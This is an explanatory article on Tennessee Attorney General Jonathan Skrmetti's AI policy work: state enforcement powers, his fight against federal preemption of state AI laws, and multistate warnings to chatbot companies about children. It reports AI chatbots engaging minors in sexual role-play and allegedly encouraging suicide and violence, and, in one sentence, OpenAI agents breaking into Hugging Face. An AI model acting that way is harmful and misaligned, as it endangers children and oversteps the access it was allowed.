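# Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti's actions on artificial intelligence

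## The attorney general's office, its powers and Skrmetti's early positions on AI

Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, has been attorney general of Tennessee since September 2022. An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer and represents the state in court and enforces its consumer-protection law. In AI policy, Skrmetti is known mainly for opposing federal bills that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws and for his part in bipartisan warnings to AI companies about chatbots that harm children.

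Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so a company that offers a chatbot nationwide must follow the consumer-protection law of every state where people use it. A state attorney general can demand the company's internal documents and sue it under those laws, without waiting for a legislature to pass one about AI. In an interview on *On the AGenda*, a podcast from the law firm Steptoe, Skrmetti described the worst case for a company as a "56 sovereign entity swarm of litigation", counting the territories and the District of Columbia along with the states.

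Before becoming attorney general, Skrmetti spent nearly a decade as a federal prosecutor, was a partner at the law firm Butler Snow in Memphis, and taught cyberlaw, according to his biography at the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). From 2018 he was chief deputy to the previous attorney general, Herbert Slatery, and helped negotiate a $26 billion multistate opioid settlement, according to the announcement Tennessee Supreme Court Selects Jonathan Skrmetti As Attorney General. He became chief counsel to Governor Bill Lee in December 2021. He told Steptoe that, of this experience, teaching cyberlaw has probably mattered most to the office's present work. He says he taught that law always lags technology, and that clumsy attempts to catch up with it or anticipate it produce bad law and inhibit innovation.

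### An attorney general whom judges appoint

Tennessee is the only state whose highest court appoints the attorney general, and the term is eight years. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, governors make the appointment in five, and Maine's legislature chooses by secret ballot, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Supreme Court*. The Tennessee court's order, *In re: Appointment of Jonathan Skrmetti* (2022), gave Skrmetti a term from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2030. Four justices signed the order, and the fifth, Sharon Lee, dissented without stating her reasons in it.

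Skrmetti argues that applying for the job instead of campaigning for it changes how companies can deal with him. Other attorneys general spend years raising money and building networks for a campaign. Skrmetti first tried to persuade other people to apply. With about four days left, others persuaded him to apply himself, and he finished his application at three in the morning. Company representatives who visit his office sometimes mention their friendship with the governor or their gifts to a local nonprofit. "You can't buy your way out of accountability," he told Steptoe, and "my incentives are completely misaligned with that approach." He thinks the selection system makes his office "a little bit nerdier" and less partisan than others.

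This has some merit, since he has no donors to court and no primary to win. But not answering to voters doesn't make him independent of the state's political leadership. WPLN's *Legal advisor to Gov. Bill Lee tapped as next Tennessee attorney general* noted that he was the third attorney general in a row to have recently been the sitting governor's legal adviser. The Tennessee Encyclopedia reports that critics also see a built-in conflict of interest in letting judges pick the state's chief lawyer, who then argues before them. Skrmetti concedes that his office has taken on more politically charged litigation than it used to, partly because Tennessee has what he calls a very aggressive conservative legislature.

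### Counsel to the state and independent enforcer

That legislature can give him work because the attorney general is primarily the state's lawyer. The Tennessee Code's *§ 8-6-109. Duties* (2021) lists his duties, which include conducting the state's civil litigation, writing legal opinions for officials who ask for them, and defending the constitutionality of statewide legislation. He can decline to defend a law only if he believes it is unconstitutional, not because he dislikes it as policy. He must then certify that belief to the speakers of both houses, who may hire other counsel to defend the law. So if someone challenged the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's 2024 law against unauthorised AI imitation of a person's voice or likeness, he would be responsible for defending it. Under the Tennessee Code's *§ 8-6-301*, state agencies may start a civil case only through his office.

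Skrmetti says of his office, "We're not policymakers." The exception is consumer protection and antitrust, where he has what he calls plenary enforcement authority. He described choosing which of those cases to bring as "the one area where I really have policymaking independence". He listens to the governor and the legislature, who also care about protecting children online, but says he would be very concerned about putting consumers' interests below the political interests of elected officials.

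The difference matters for AI because he can decide on his own to sue a chatbot company, but his clients' politics count in a dispute with the federal government. Before 2025 his office often sued federal agencies for overreach, with considerable success by his account. Since the change of administration he has left most such challenges to Democratic states. He told Steptoe that joining in is "not really viable for us" given Tennessee's position. He still wants courts to limit federal executive power whichever party holds the White House.

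### The Tennessee Consumer Protection Act

His main tool against companies is the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act of 1977 (TCPA), the state's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Tennessee Code's *§ 47-18-104. Unfair or deceptive acts prohibited* (2019) bans these practices in general, makes them a misdemeanour, and then lists some fifty specific offences. Many date from particular scandals over wound-back odometers, secondhand mattresses or fake going-out-of-business sales. Two are obviously relevant to AI products. Item 5 forbids sellers to claim that goods or services have characteristics, uses or benefits that they do not have, which would apply to a company that advertised a chatbot as safe for children while knowing it was not. Item 27, which only the attorney general may enforce, covers "any other act or practice which is deceptive to the consumer".

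Private individuals can also sue, but on narrower terms. Under the Tennessee Code's *§ 47-18-109. Private Right of Action* (2020), a plaintiff seeking damages must have suffered an "ascertainable loss of money or property" from one of the listed practices. The court may triple the damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. Anyone affected by a violation may also seek an injunction, unless the attorney general has already begun a proceeding. No one may bring a class action for damages. Parents whose complaint is a child's distress, and whose only financial loss is perhaps a small subscription fee, would get little from this part of the act, so the attorney general's powers matter much more for that kind of harm.

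Skrmetti's cases usually start with a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents, written answers or testimony before a lawsuit is filed. *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, the law firm Kelley Drye's early 2023 account of a talk with two of his senior staff, adds that his suits under the act face no statute of limitations, whereas private plaintiffs have one year to sue. In 2024 the Tennessee General Assembly widened the demand power through *Public Chapter No. 776*, which lets him send a demand to anyone with relevant information. The law also protects the confidentiality of evidence that another state's investigators obtained through a similar demand and shared with him, just as it protects evidence from his own demands.

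To sue, he needs reason to believe that a company has broken the act, is breaking it or, on information from another law enforcement agency, is about to. He must normally give ten days' notice, so that the company can argue against the suit. The Tennessee Code's *§ 47-18-108. Restraining Orders or Injunctions* (2020) then allows a court to

- stop the practice by a temporary or permanent injunction;
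- make the company restore money or property that consumers lost;
- revoke its licence to do business in the state, for knowing and persistent violations;
- order it to pay the state's investigation and legal costs;
- impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation, and up to $2,000 for each knowing breach of an injunction.

The 2024 amendment kept the $1,000 ceiling, and the amendment history in the Tennessee Code's *§ 47-18-108 — Restraining orders or injunctions* (2026) shows no later change. The sum looks trivial for a large AI company, but the total depends on how violations are counted. The 2024 act also set a separate penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for anyone who knowingly uses an unlawful practice that targets people under 18, people aged 60 or over, or current and former members of the armed forces. A court may count each targeted consumer whom the company solicited,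 or each advertisement, as one violation. If it counted by child, a company that had knowingly targeted 10,000 minors would face a ceiling of $100 million under this provision, on top of the ordinary penalties. In setting the ordinary penalty, judges may weigh the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public and the company's ability to pay, and they may stay well below the maximum. Skrmetti says that in big multistate cases his office often cares more about the injunction than about the money.

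The same 2024 act rewrote Tennessee's antitrust law to let Skrmetti sue over monopolies and price-fixing on behalf of the state's residents and recover triple damages for them. He accepts that some concentration in the AI industry is unavoidable because building the most advanced models takes so much money, and he thinks regulators should watch the industry more closely for that reason.

### Preemption and the multistate letter

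Nearly all of these powers rest on state law, which Congress can override through preemption. A state's rule gives way when a valid federal statute bars states from regulating something or conflicts with what the state requires. Preemption can be narrow, as when one federal standard replaces the states' versions of it, or it can displace a whole field of state law. Congress can also preempt state laws without replacing them, which was Skrmetti's chief complaint about the moratorium, the 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

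Attorneys general often begin pressing Congress or a company with a multistate letter, a public letter signed by many AGs. It is not legally binding, even on the signatories. Skrmetti told Steptoe that the signatories of the August 2025 letter to AI companies about chatbots and children were "planting a marker", so that a company could not claim surprise if they took further action. He also thinks a warning is fairer than going straight to court, because his tools are so heavy-handed. Tennessee relied on such letters before AI was much of an issue. His staff spoke in early 2023 of the "power of the pen", according to Kelley Drye.

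A signature on a multistate letter is only modest evidence of commitment. Skrmetti says that in many multistate efforts, a few states put in the resources and the rest are "along for the ride". The order of the names usually shows which states led, because those that organised the letter sign first and the others follow in alphabetical order. His own AI letters from before 2025 look rather different when the order of the names is taken into account.

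### The AI letters of 2023 and 2024

The first went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was seeking views on how to hold AI systems accountable. Twenty-three attorneys general signed. They asked for robust transparency, reliable testing and assessment, and government oversight and enforcement for high-risk uses. They wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, with closer attention to AI that helps make decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Federal Agency to Prioritize Transparent, Risk-Based Approach* (2023), a press release from the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, says only that Skrmetti "joined" the others. But it lists Tennessee, Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut before the other states, which are in alphabetical order starting with Arizona. These four probably led the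 effort, since a Tennessee press release would naturally list Tennessee first but would have no other clear reason to put the other three next. Two of the four had Republican attorneys general and two had Democrats.

At this stage Skrmetti followed other states on protecting children from AI. In September 2023 the attorneys general of 54 states and territories wrote to Congress about AI and child sexual abuse material. The letter described software that learns from photographs of abused children to make new images, or that combines such photographs with innocent pictures of other children. The attorneys general wanted an expert commission to study the problem and legislation expressly extending existing bans to AI-generated material. South Carolina led the effort, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Urges Congress to Study AI and Its Harmful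 Effects*. Skrmetti commented, "We were not vigilant enough during the rise of social media", a comparison he has used ever since.

Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, then introduced a bill to create such a commission. It would have recommended ways to help police prevent, detect and prosecute child exploitation crimes that involve AI. Skrmetti and 43 other attorneys general endorsed the bill in June 2024, again in a letter led by South Carolina. In *TN AG Endorses the Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2024), he cited both the risk of serious abuse and AI's "incredible potential to promote prosperity".

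Two months later, Skrmetti led a letter with a very different tone, responding to the Treasury Department's request for comments on AI in financial services on behalf of 15 states, all with Republican attorneys general. He accused the Biden administration of abusing its power over finance to impose "activist mandates" and warned against letting "ideological orthodoxy" hold back AI, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *TN AG Leads 15-State Letter Urging Biden Administration to Avoid Politicizing AI* (2024). The signatories told the Treasury to focus on financial reliability and consumer protection, and not to use AI rules for environmental or social goals. They also warned against rules that might help banks cut off customers such as church missionaries or cryptocurrency entrepreneurs. Only five of the 15 states, including Tennessee, had signed the NTIA letter the year before.

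The partisan part of the letter concerns the Biden administration's motives more than AI. The 15 also made requests that had little to do with party, asking the Treasury not to preempt state oversight of financial services and to respect the states as co-equal enforcers of privacy, consumer-protection and antitrust law. Those requests are broadly consistent with the 2023 call for government enforcement where the risks are high. Skrmetti's concern for children predates all the letters. In early 2023 his staff were already naming social media's effect on children as a high priority.

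In 2024 it was harder to tell how firmly Skrmetti supported state authority, because a Republican attorney general takes little political risk in defending it against a Democratic administration's Treasury Department. Better evidence came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed the moratorium.

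## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill's text, in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defined the last term very broadly, to cover any process based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A landlord's formula for scoring tenants could have qualified.

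The bill made exceptions for

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to simplify procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people adopt it more easily;
- requirements that come from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats AI like other systems with comparable functions;
- reasonable, cost-based fees and bonds that also treat AI like those other systems;
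- provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

The House added the criminal exception shortly before passing the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

By then Skrmetti was already campaigning against the moratorium, even though it was part of his own party's most important bill. On 16 May he announced a multistate letter asking Congress to reject it. Tennessee led the letter with Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, and another 36 attorneys general signed it. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), Skrmetti argued that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech", so ending the states' efforts would guarantee repeated violations of privacy, consumer-protection and antitrust law. The signatories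 also objected that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones.

In June he joined a virtual press conference with Washington's Democratic attorney general, Nick Brown, and two senators who opposed the moratorium: Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. "We want America to be AI dominant," Skrmetti said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, but ten years without state enforcement would leave people "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". He made a similar case to conservative Christian listeners in an interview reported in The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans 'Manipulated'* (2025). "Technology moves fast and Congress moves slow," he said. He planned to brief senators from both parties that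 week.

### Would the moratorium have left consumers unprotected?

Skrmetti warned in a press release that the moratorium would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". This was an exaggeration, because federal law would still have applied, and so, probably, would most general state law. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* concluded that the ban covered only laws that specifically target AI. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* also predicted that generally applicable laws would survive. On this interpretation, Skrmetti could still have used the TCPA against a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for children, because the act also prohibits such claims about other products, such as toys.

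But the company could have based an argument on the bill's drafting, which joined the first three exceptions with the word "and". Read literally, this required a law to satisfy all three, so even a general law would have survived only if its main purpose was to facilitate AI. A consumer-protection act plainly doesn't have that purpose. A court might well have rejected this reading, because it gives the words about generally applicable laws almost no effect, and IAPP treated the exceptions as separate. Skrmetti could also have answered that the TCPA doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exception. A suit over false advertising would probably have been fairly safe from preemption. A suit over a chatbot's design would have been riskier, because a company could have argued that the state was using a general law to set design requirements for AI.

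Tennessee had another argument under the House text because the TCPA makes unfair and deceptive practices a misdemeanour. The bill protected any provision "to the extent" that violating it carries a criminal penalty. This wording might have protected civil suits under the same provision, or only prosecutions. The Senate Commerce Committee then removed the criminal exception from its version, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out (ARI, 2025).

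Skrmetti's warning was much more accurate about laws written specifically for AI. States could have gone on passing them, but there would have been little point if nobody could enforce them. The Senate Commerce Committee listed several kinds that would have fallen:

- laws on how companies develop and deploy AI;
- parts of privacy laws that deal with automated decisions;
- victims' rights to sue over AI-generated sexual images;
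- civil rules on deepfakes in political advertising;
- rules on how state agencies buy and use AI.

The committee thought that laws protecting performers from AI copies might also be preempted, and Blackburn worried in particular about Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The Washington Stand estimated that about 75 existing laws were at stake, while Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100.

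General law is a poor substitute for some AI laws. To win under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act, Skrmetti has to show that a company did something unfair or deceptive, usually after people have been hurt. An AI law can require a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, even if no one has been harmed. Under the moratorium, Skrmetti could still have punished many familiar kinds of wrongdoing, but Tennessee could not have enforced new rules for problems that its older laws don't cover well.

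### How the moratorium failed

Under the Senate committee's text of 5 June, as ARI described it, a state that regulated AI would lose federal broadband subsidies. The condition applied to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Whether it also threatened much larger existing broadband funds was disputed. In principle, a state could have given up the money and kept enforcing its AI laws.

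Late in June, Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had proposed the Senate version. It cut the ban to five years and, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), allowed states to enforce general laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". This was in one way worse for Skrmetti's own cases than the House text, because a company he sued under the TCPA could have asked the court to decide whether the suit burdened AI too much.

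Blackburn dropped the deal within 24 hours. IAPP reported that she told the Senate that Congress "cannot legislate on emerging technology" and listed privacy and AI bills it had failed to pass while the states had acted. Skrmetti had been saying much the same for weeks. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium from the bill, which Trump signed three days later.

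The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, so many of the 99 may have accepted preemption on better terms. Skrmetti's influence on the result is also hard to judge. He co-led the main letter from attorneys general and campaigned alongside Blackburn, whose change of mind proved decisive. But 260 state lawmakers and some 140 civil-society organisations also opposed the moratorium, and Blackburn had her own reasons to protect Tennessee's musicians.

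### The defence bill and the executive order

Within five months, in November 2025, House Republicans were considering adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

On 25 November, 36 attorneys general sent Congress another letter. Skrmetti signed it, but NAAG (2025) lists New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah as the lead states. They asked Congress to work with the states on federal regulation and warned of "disastrous consequences" if it blocked state laws before setting any national standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*. Skrmetti's signature indicates that he had not changed his mind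 since May, though it isn't evidence that he put much work into this second fight. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the ban.

Trump then tried to act without Congress by issuing an executive order on 11 December. *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, an analysis by Simon, Levi and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, reports that the order told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and deny those states some leftover BEAD money. Two other agencies were to look for ways to preempt state law through a federal disclosure standard and the existing federal ban on deceptive business practices. White House advisers were to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules but leave child-safety laws alone.

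None of this cancelled a state law, because an executive order directs the executive branch and is not a statute that can preempt state law. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law with regulations, but only where Congress has given them the power, and Simon and colleagues doubted that it had done so here. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a particular state law was unconstitutional or already preempted by federal law. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that states could continue to enforce their laws until a court or Congress acted.

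Skrmetti does not appear to have commented publicly on the order or challenged it in court. By contrast, after a leaked draft threatened to withhold funds from Colorado over its law against AI discrimination, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to "turn to the courts" if the administration adopted the draft. He made the promise in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*.

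Colorado was a more obvious target than Tennessee, and the order's exemption for child safety covered the issue Skrmetti cares about most. Politics probably also mattered, since he was already leaving most lawsuits against the current administration to Democratic states. He was willing to oppose preemption in Congress, where he could work with a Republican senator from Tennessee, but a lawsuit would have set his state directly against a Republican president.

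### The children's safety bills of 2026

In 2026 the dispute moved to bills about protecting children online, and Skrmetti again took a leading part. The first was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which has House and Senate versions. On 10 February, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress asking it to pass the Senate version. Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the letter, according to NAAG (2026).

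The Senate bill, S. 1748, would impose a duty of care on online platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. States could still pass and enforce stronger protections. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) said the House bill, H.R. 6484, contained "expansive preemption language". Skrmetti praised the Senate for setting strong national standards while respecting the states' ability to respond to new threats.

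The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), H.R. 7757, went further and dealt with AI directly. According to the law blog Regulatory Oversight (2026), its protections would require platforms to turn off addictive personalised feeds for minors by default, work to prevent harms such as cyberbullying and sexual exploitation, and give parents tools to monitor their children's use of apps. The same four states nonetheless led a letter against it from 44 attorneys general on 26 May.

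Title IV of the bill sets federal rules for AI chatbots, and section 407 preempts state chatbot laws that conflict with them. According to the letter, which the Hawaii Attorney General (2026) published, these rules have a "gaping enforcement loophole" for chat functions that are "incidental" to a platform's main purpose. A social network might argue that the chatbot inside its app is exempt. If courts also decided that the federal rules displaced state law for such chatbots, neither the federal rules nor state chatbot laws would protect the children who used them. How often that would happen depends on what counts as a conflict. A state law that demands more than the federal minimum doesn't necessarily conflict with it, because a company can comply with both.

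The letter also objects that the bill's main child-safety provisions expressly disclaim any duty of care. It adds that state attorneys general could enforce parts of the act, but the federal government could intervene and take precedence in every case. Skrmetti said the bill would "hand Big Tech a shield instead of setting a standard" (Tennessee Attorney General, 2026).

In June the White House and members of Congress were discussing a deal to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for support for child-safety legislation, but they had not agreed on any text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Such a deal would put Skrmetti in a difficult position because he wants the federal child-safety law but not the preemption.

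In early November he and the attorneys general of Connecticut, Hawaii and Ohio led a third letter, in which 45 attorneys general again urged Congress to pass the Senate's KOSA. By then many states had reached a $17 billion settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that included new safeguards for minors. The attorneys general argued that a settlement binds only one company and eventually expires, whereas KOSA's duty of care would last and apply to every social media and gaming platform, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (2026). Congress had still not passed KOSA by late November.

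Skrmetti did not join a broader appeal on AI that September. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents, international cooperation to control the pace of AI's advancement, and a ban on preempting state laws. Neither the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) nor ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) lists Tennessee among the signatories.

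Skrmetti has given no public reason for not signing the letter, and attorneys general decline to sign letters for many reasons. But the call to slow AI down fits badly with his hope that America will dominate the field, and Oklahoma's attorney general was the only Republican to sign. By contrast, dozens of attorneys general from both parties signed the letters he led on children's safety.

### Fifty rulebooks or one

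Supporters of preemption argue that because an AI company usually offers the same product across the country, it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain different versions. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in a Lawfare article quoted by IAPP, warned that a patchwork of "conflicting and costly" rules would weaken American companies at a critical moment in their competition with China. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have asked for national standards. Some Democrats also support preemption, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who backed the 2025 moratorium.

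Others rely on the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. "AI doesn't understand state borders," one supporter told Fortune (2025). That is a good reason to think Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, but it doesn't settle whether Congress should.

The cost argument is strongest for rules about how companies train and test their models, since companies don't want to train a separate model for each state. It is weaker for rules about fraud or sexual conversations with children, where a single careful design could probably satisfy most states. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating the national standard that the companies say they want.

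Skrmetti accepts part of the case for preemption. In the interview that The Washington Stand reported, he said he didn't want lawsuits or legislation to "kneecap the American industry" while China develops its own products. He thinks a uniform federal regime would be ideal, provided states could help enforce it.

Weiser has described a similar idea in more detail. He would accept federal preemption of state rules in most areas once Congress had passed a strong framework, with state attorneys general enforcing its standards. He concedes that a "patchwork quilt" of state laws creates unnecessary costs, citing Colorado's own law on companies that use AI in hiring and similar decisions.

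Weiser's position is easier to reconcile with uniformity than Skrmetti's. Skrmetti says the Senate's KOSA strikes the right balance, but it sets a national minimum and lets every state add to it, so companies could still face fifty sets of additional rules. Skrmetti might reply that Congress is too slow to be the only source of rules for such a fast-changing technology. If so, he wants states to keep writing rules as well as enforcing federal ones, which would leave the regime he calls ideal not very uniform in practice.

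## Warnings to AI companies about children, and the enforcement that followed

In May 2025, while campaigning against the moratorium, Skrmetti joined a multistate letter to Meta about Meta AI, its chatbot on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. The chatbot often plays an invented character. Meta designed some characters to imitate celebrities, such as the wrestler and actor John Cena, and approved others that users had made. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025), journalists had found that the Cena character described a sexual encounter to a user posing as a 14-year-old girl and noted that the encounter was illegal. Some user-made characters played children in sexual scenarios with adults.

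Twenty-eight attorneys general, led by South Carolina's, signed the letter. They gave Meta until 10 June to say whether it had deliberately removed safeguards so that minors could take part in sexual role-play, whether minors still could, and whether it planned to stop this. They also criticised Meta for failing to warn parents, as the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025) noted. Skrmetti said the problems reported at Meta would be "just the first of many AI-based horrors" if Congress passed the moratorium.

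### The letter of August 2025

That August, the press uncovered Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, which suggested that the problem came partly from company policy. The guidelines allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", 404 Media reported, and to talk about a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness", according to Quartz.

On 25 August Skrmetti and the attorneys general of Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led a group of 44 attorneys general in sending a letter to AI companies. Two of the four leaders were Republicans and two were Democrats. The signatories came from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025). They wrote to the large AI developers (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Perplexity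 and Apple) and to smaller firms known for companion chatbots, which are AI programs built to hold an ongoing, personal or emotional conversation with a user. The smaller firms were Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika.

In the letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published, the signatories said they were "uniformly revolted" by Meta's apparent disregard for children's emotional well-being. They also cited two lawsuits involving Character.AI, the chatbot service run by Character Technologies. In one, a parent alleged that a chatbot persuaded a child to commit suicide. In the other, a chatbot allegedly told a teenager that it was okay to kill parents who limited screen time, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*.

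The attorneys general said that the conduct at Meta appeared to break their states' criminal laws, and that companies have a legal obligation to children as consumers. The consumer argument is more useful to Skrmetti because his office can start criminal prosecutions only "in very narrow circumstances", as he told Steptoe.

The attorneys general made broad demands, asking that company policies include guardrails against sexualising children and telling the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator", according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). They promised to use "every facet of our authority" and closed with the warning "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it", but they proposed no specific enforcement action.

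Skrmetti thinks chatbots may be worse for children than social media was. He argued in a podcast interview, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Warns of AI Risks to Children* (2026), that a chatbot can quickly adapt to an individual child's emotions and vulnerabilities, and may then reinforce thoughts of self-harm or violence. He still opposes blanket restrictions, partly because he sees promise in AI tutors and therapeutic chatbots.

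### Why it matters who approved the rule

Meta said the examples in its guidelines were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them. Skrmetti's main complaint was that anyone had approved them. "It's one thing for an algorithm to go astray", he said, because a company can fix that, but he thought it much worse for a company's leaders to adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming".

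A company that advertises a chatbot as safe can violate the TCPA even if it sincerely believes the claim. But a knowing violation can be far more expensive, because it is the only kind that can bring the act's higher penalty for targeting minors.

A written rule also makes the case easier to prove because it shows that employees considered the conduct and accepted it, while one disturbing conversation may show only that a model is unpredictable. If the company was meanwhile telling parents that its product was safe, a state has the core of a deception case.

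A faulty model is harder to distinguish from a bad rule once the company knows about the fault. If employees see reports of sexual conversations with children and leave the chatbot unchanged, that is also a management decision, even if nobody writes it down. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the signatories accused AI companies of much the same thing, alleging that they know they may be exposing children to sexualised content and choose not to protect them.

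Companies may also respond by writing less down, but Skrmetti would prefer them to listen to employees who object. He told Steptoe that companies need people who will warn that outsiders may read a policy and think its writers "are either crazy or evil or both". He accepts that people can disagree about how much affection a chatbot should show a user, but not about sexualised conversation with an eight-year-old.

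### What the letter could achieve

Skrmetti told Steptoe that the August letter was a marker and that he didn't need an ongoing conversation with the companies about it, but he expected "emphatic follow-up at some point" if the giant AI companies continued to misbehave. He advises a company that receives such a letter to contact the lead states and find out whether they are already investigating or only giving a warning. If his office wants evidence, it would usually rather have a few documents that show how the company made a decision than 40,000 that don't. He says such conversations have led him to hold off on suing some companies, though he is still investigating them.

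A company can ignore a warning letter, but doing so carries some risk. It could hardly claim later that it had never considered the danger, and a court might count that against it when deciding whether it acted knowingly. Still, a general warning to 13 recipients doesn't prove that any one of them knew about a particular fault in its own chatbot.

It is hard to show that the letter changed what companies did. Meta had disowned its guidelines when the press first reported them, so the letter did not cause that. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, but it was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families. In December a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 recipients to demand stronger safeguards, according to Connecticut Attorney General William Tong, a member of the coalition.

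### Free speech and platform immunity

If a state sues over what a chatbot says, the company has two likely defences. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally shields online services from liability for what other people post.

Section 230 looks like the weaker defence, because the company's own system writes the chatbot's replies. A company might still argue that a user supplied the content by designing the character or steering the conversation. The free-speech question is more open. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech in a case brought by Megan Garcia, who blames the company for her son's suicide. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle that case and four others, as Duffy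 reported for CNN, so no appeal court will decide the question in those cases.

A deception claim avoids much of this trouble because the state sues over what the company itself told parents. False advertising is not protected speech, and the company's own statements are not content posted by someone else. But the company could, in principle, end the deception by no longer claiming that its product is safe, without making the product any safer. To force a change in design, a state may have to argue that the design itself is unfair, which gives the company more room to raise both defences.

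Skrmetti sued Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, under the TCPA on 18 December 2025. The lawsuit relies heavily on the allegation that the company deceived parents by promising a safe environment that it knew was dangerous. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Tennessee Files Lawsuit Against Roblox Over Child Safety Misrepresentations* (2025), he compared Roblox to "a creepy cargo van lingering at the edge of a playground". The state says that Roblox lets children of any age open accounts without verified parental consent and lets users of all ages communicate, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee sues Roblox, citing long-standing concerns about child safety*. The state argues that these practices contradict the company's claim to be family-friendly.

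The danger in this case comes mostly from human predators rather than AI. The same legal theory would also apply to a chatbot company that promised parents that its product was safe while its staff knew about sexual conversations with minors.

In September 2026 Skrmetti's office announced that the Chancery Court of Williamson County had refused to dismiss the case, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Newsroom* (2026). Tennessee still has to prove its allegations, because at this stage a court generally assumes they are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. In May an Iowa court had similarly allowed that state's deception claims against Roblox to go ahead, along with some of its claims about unfair practices, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026).

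### The Meta settlement

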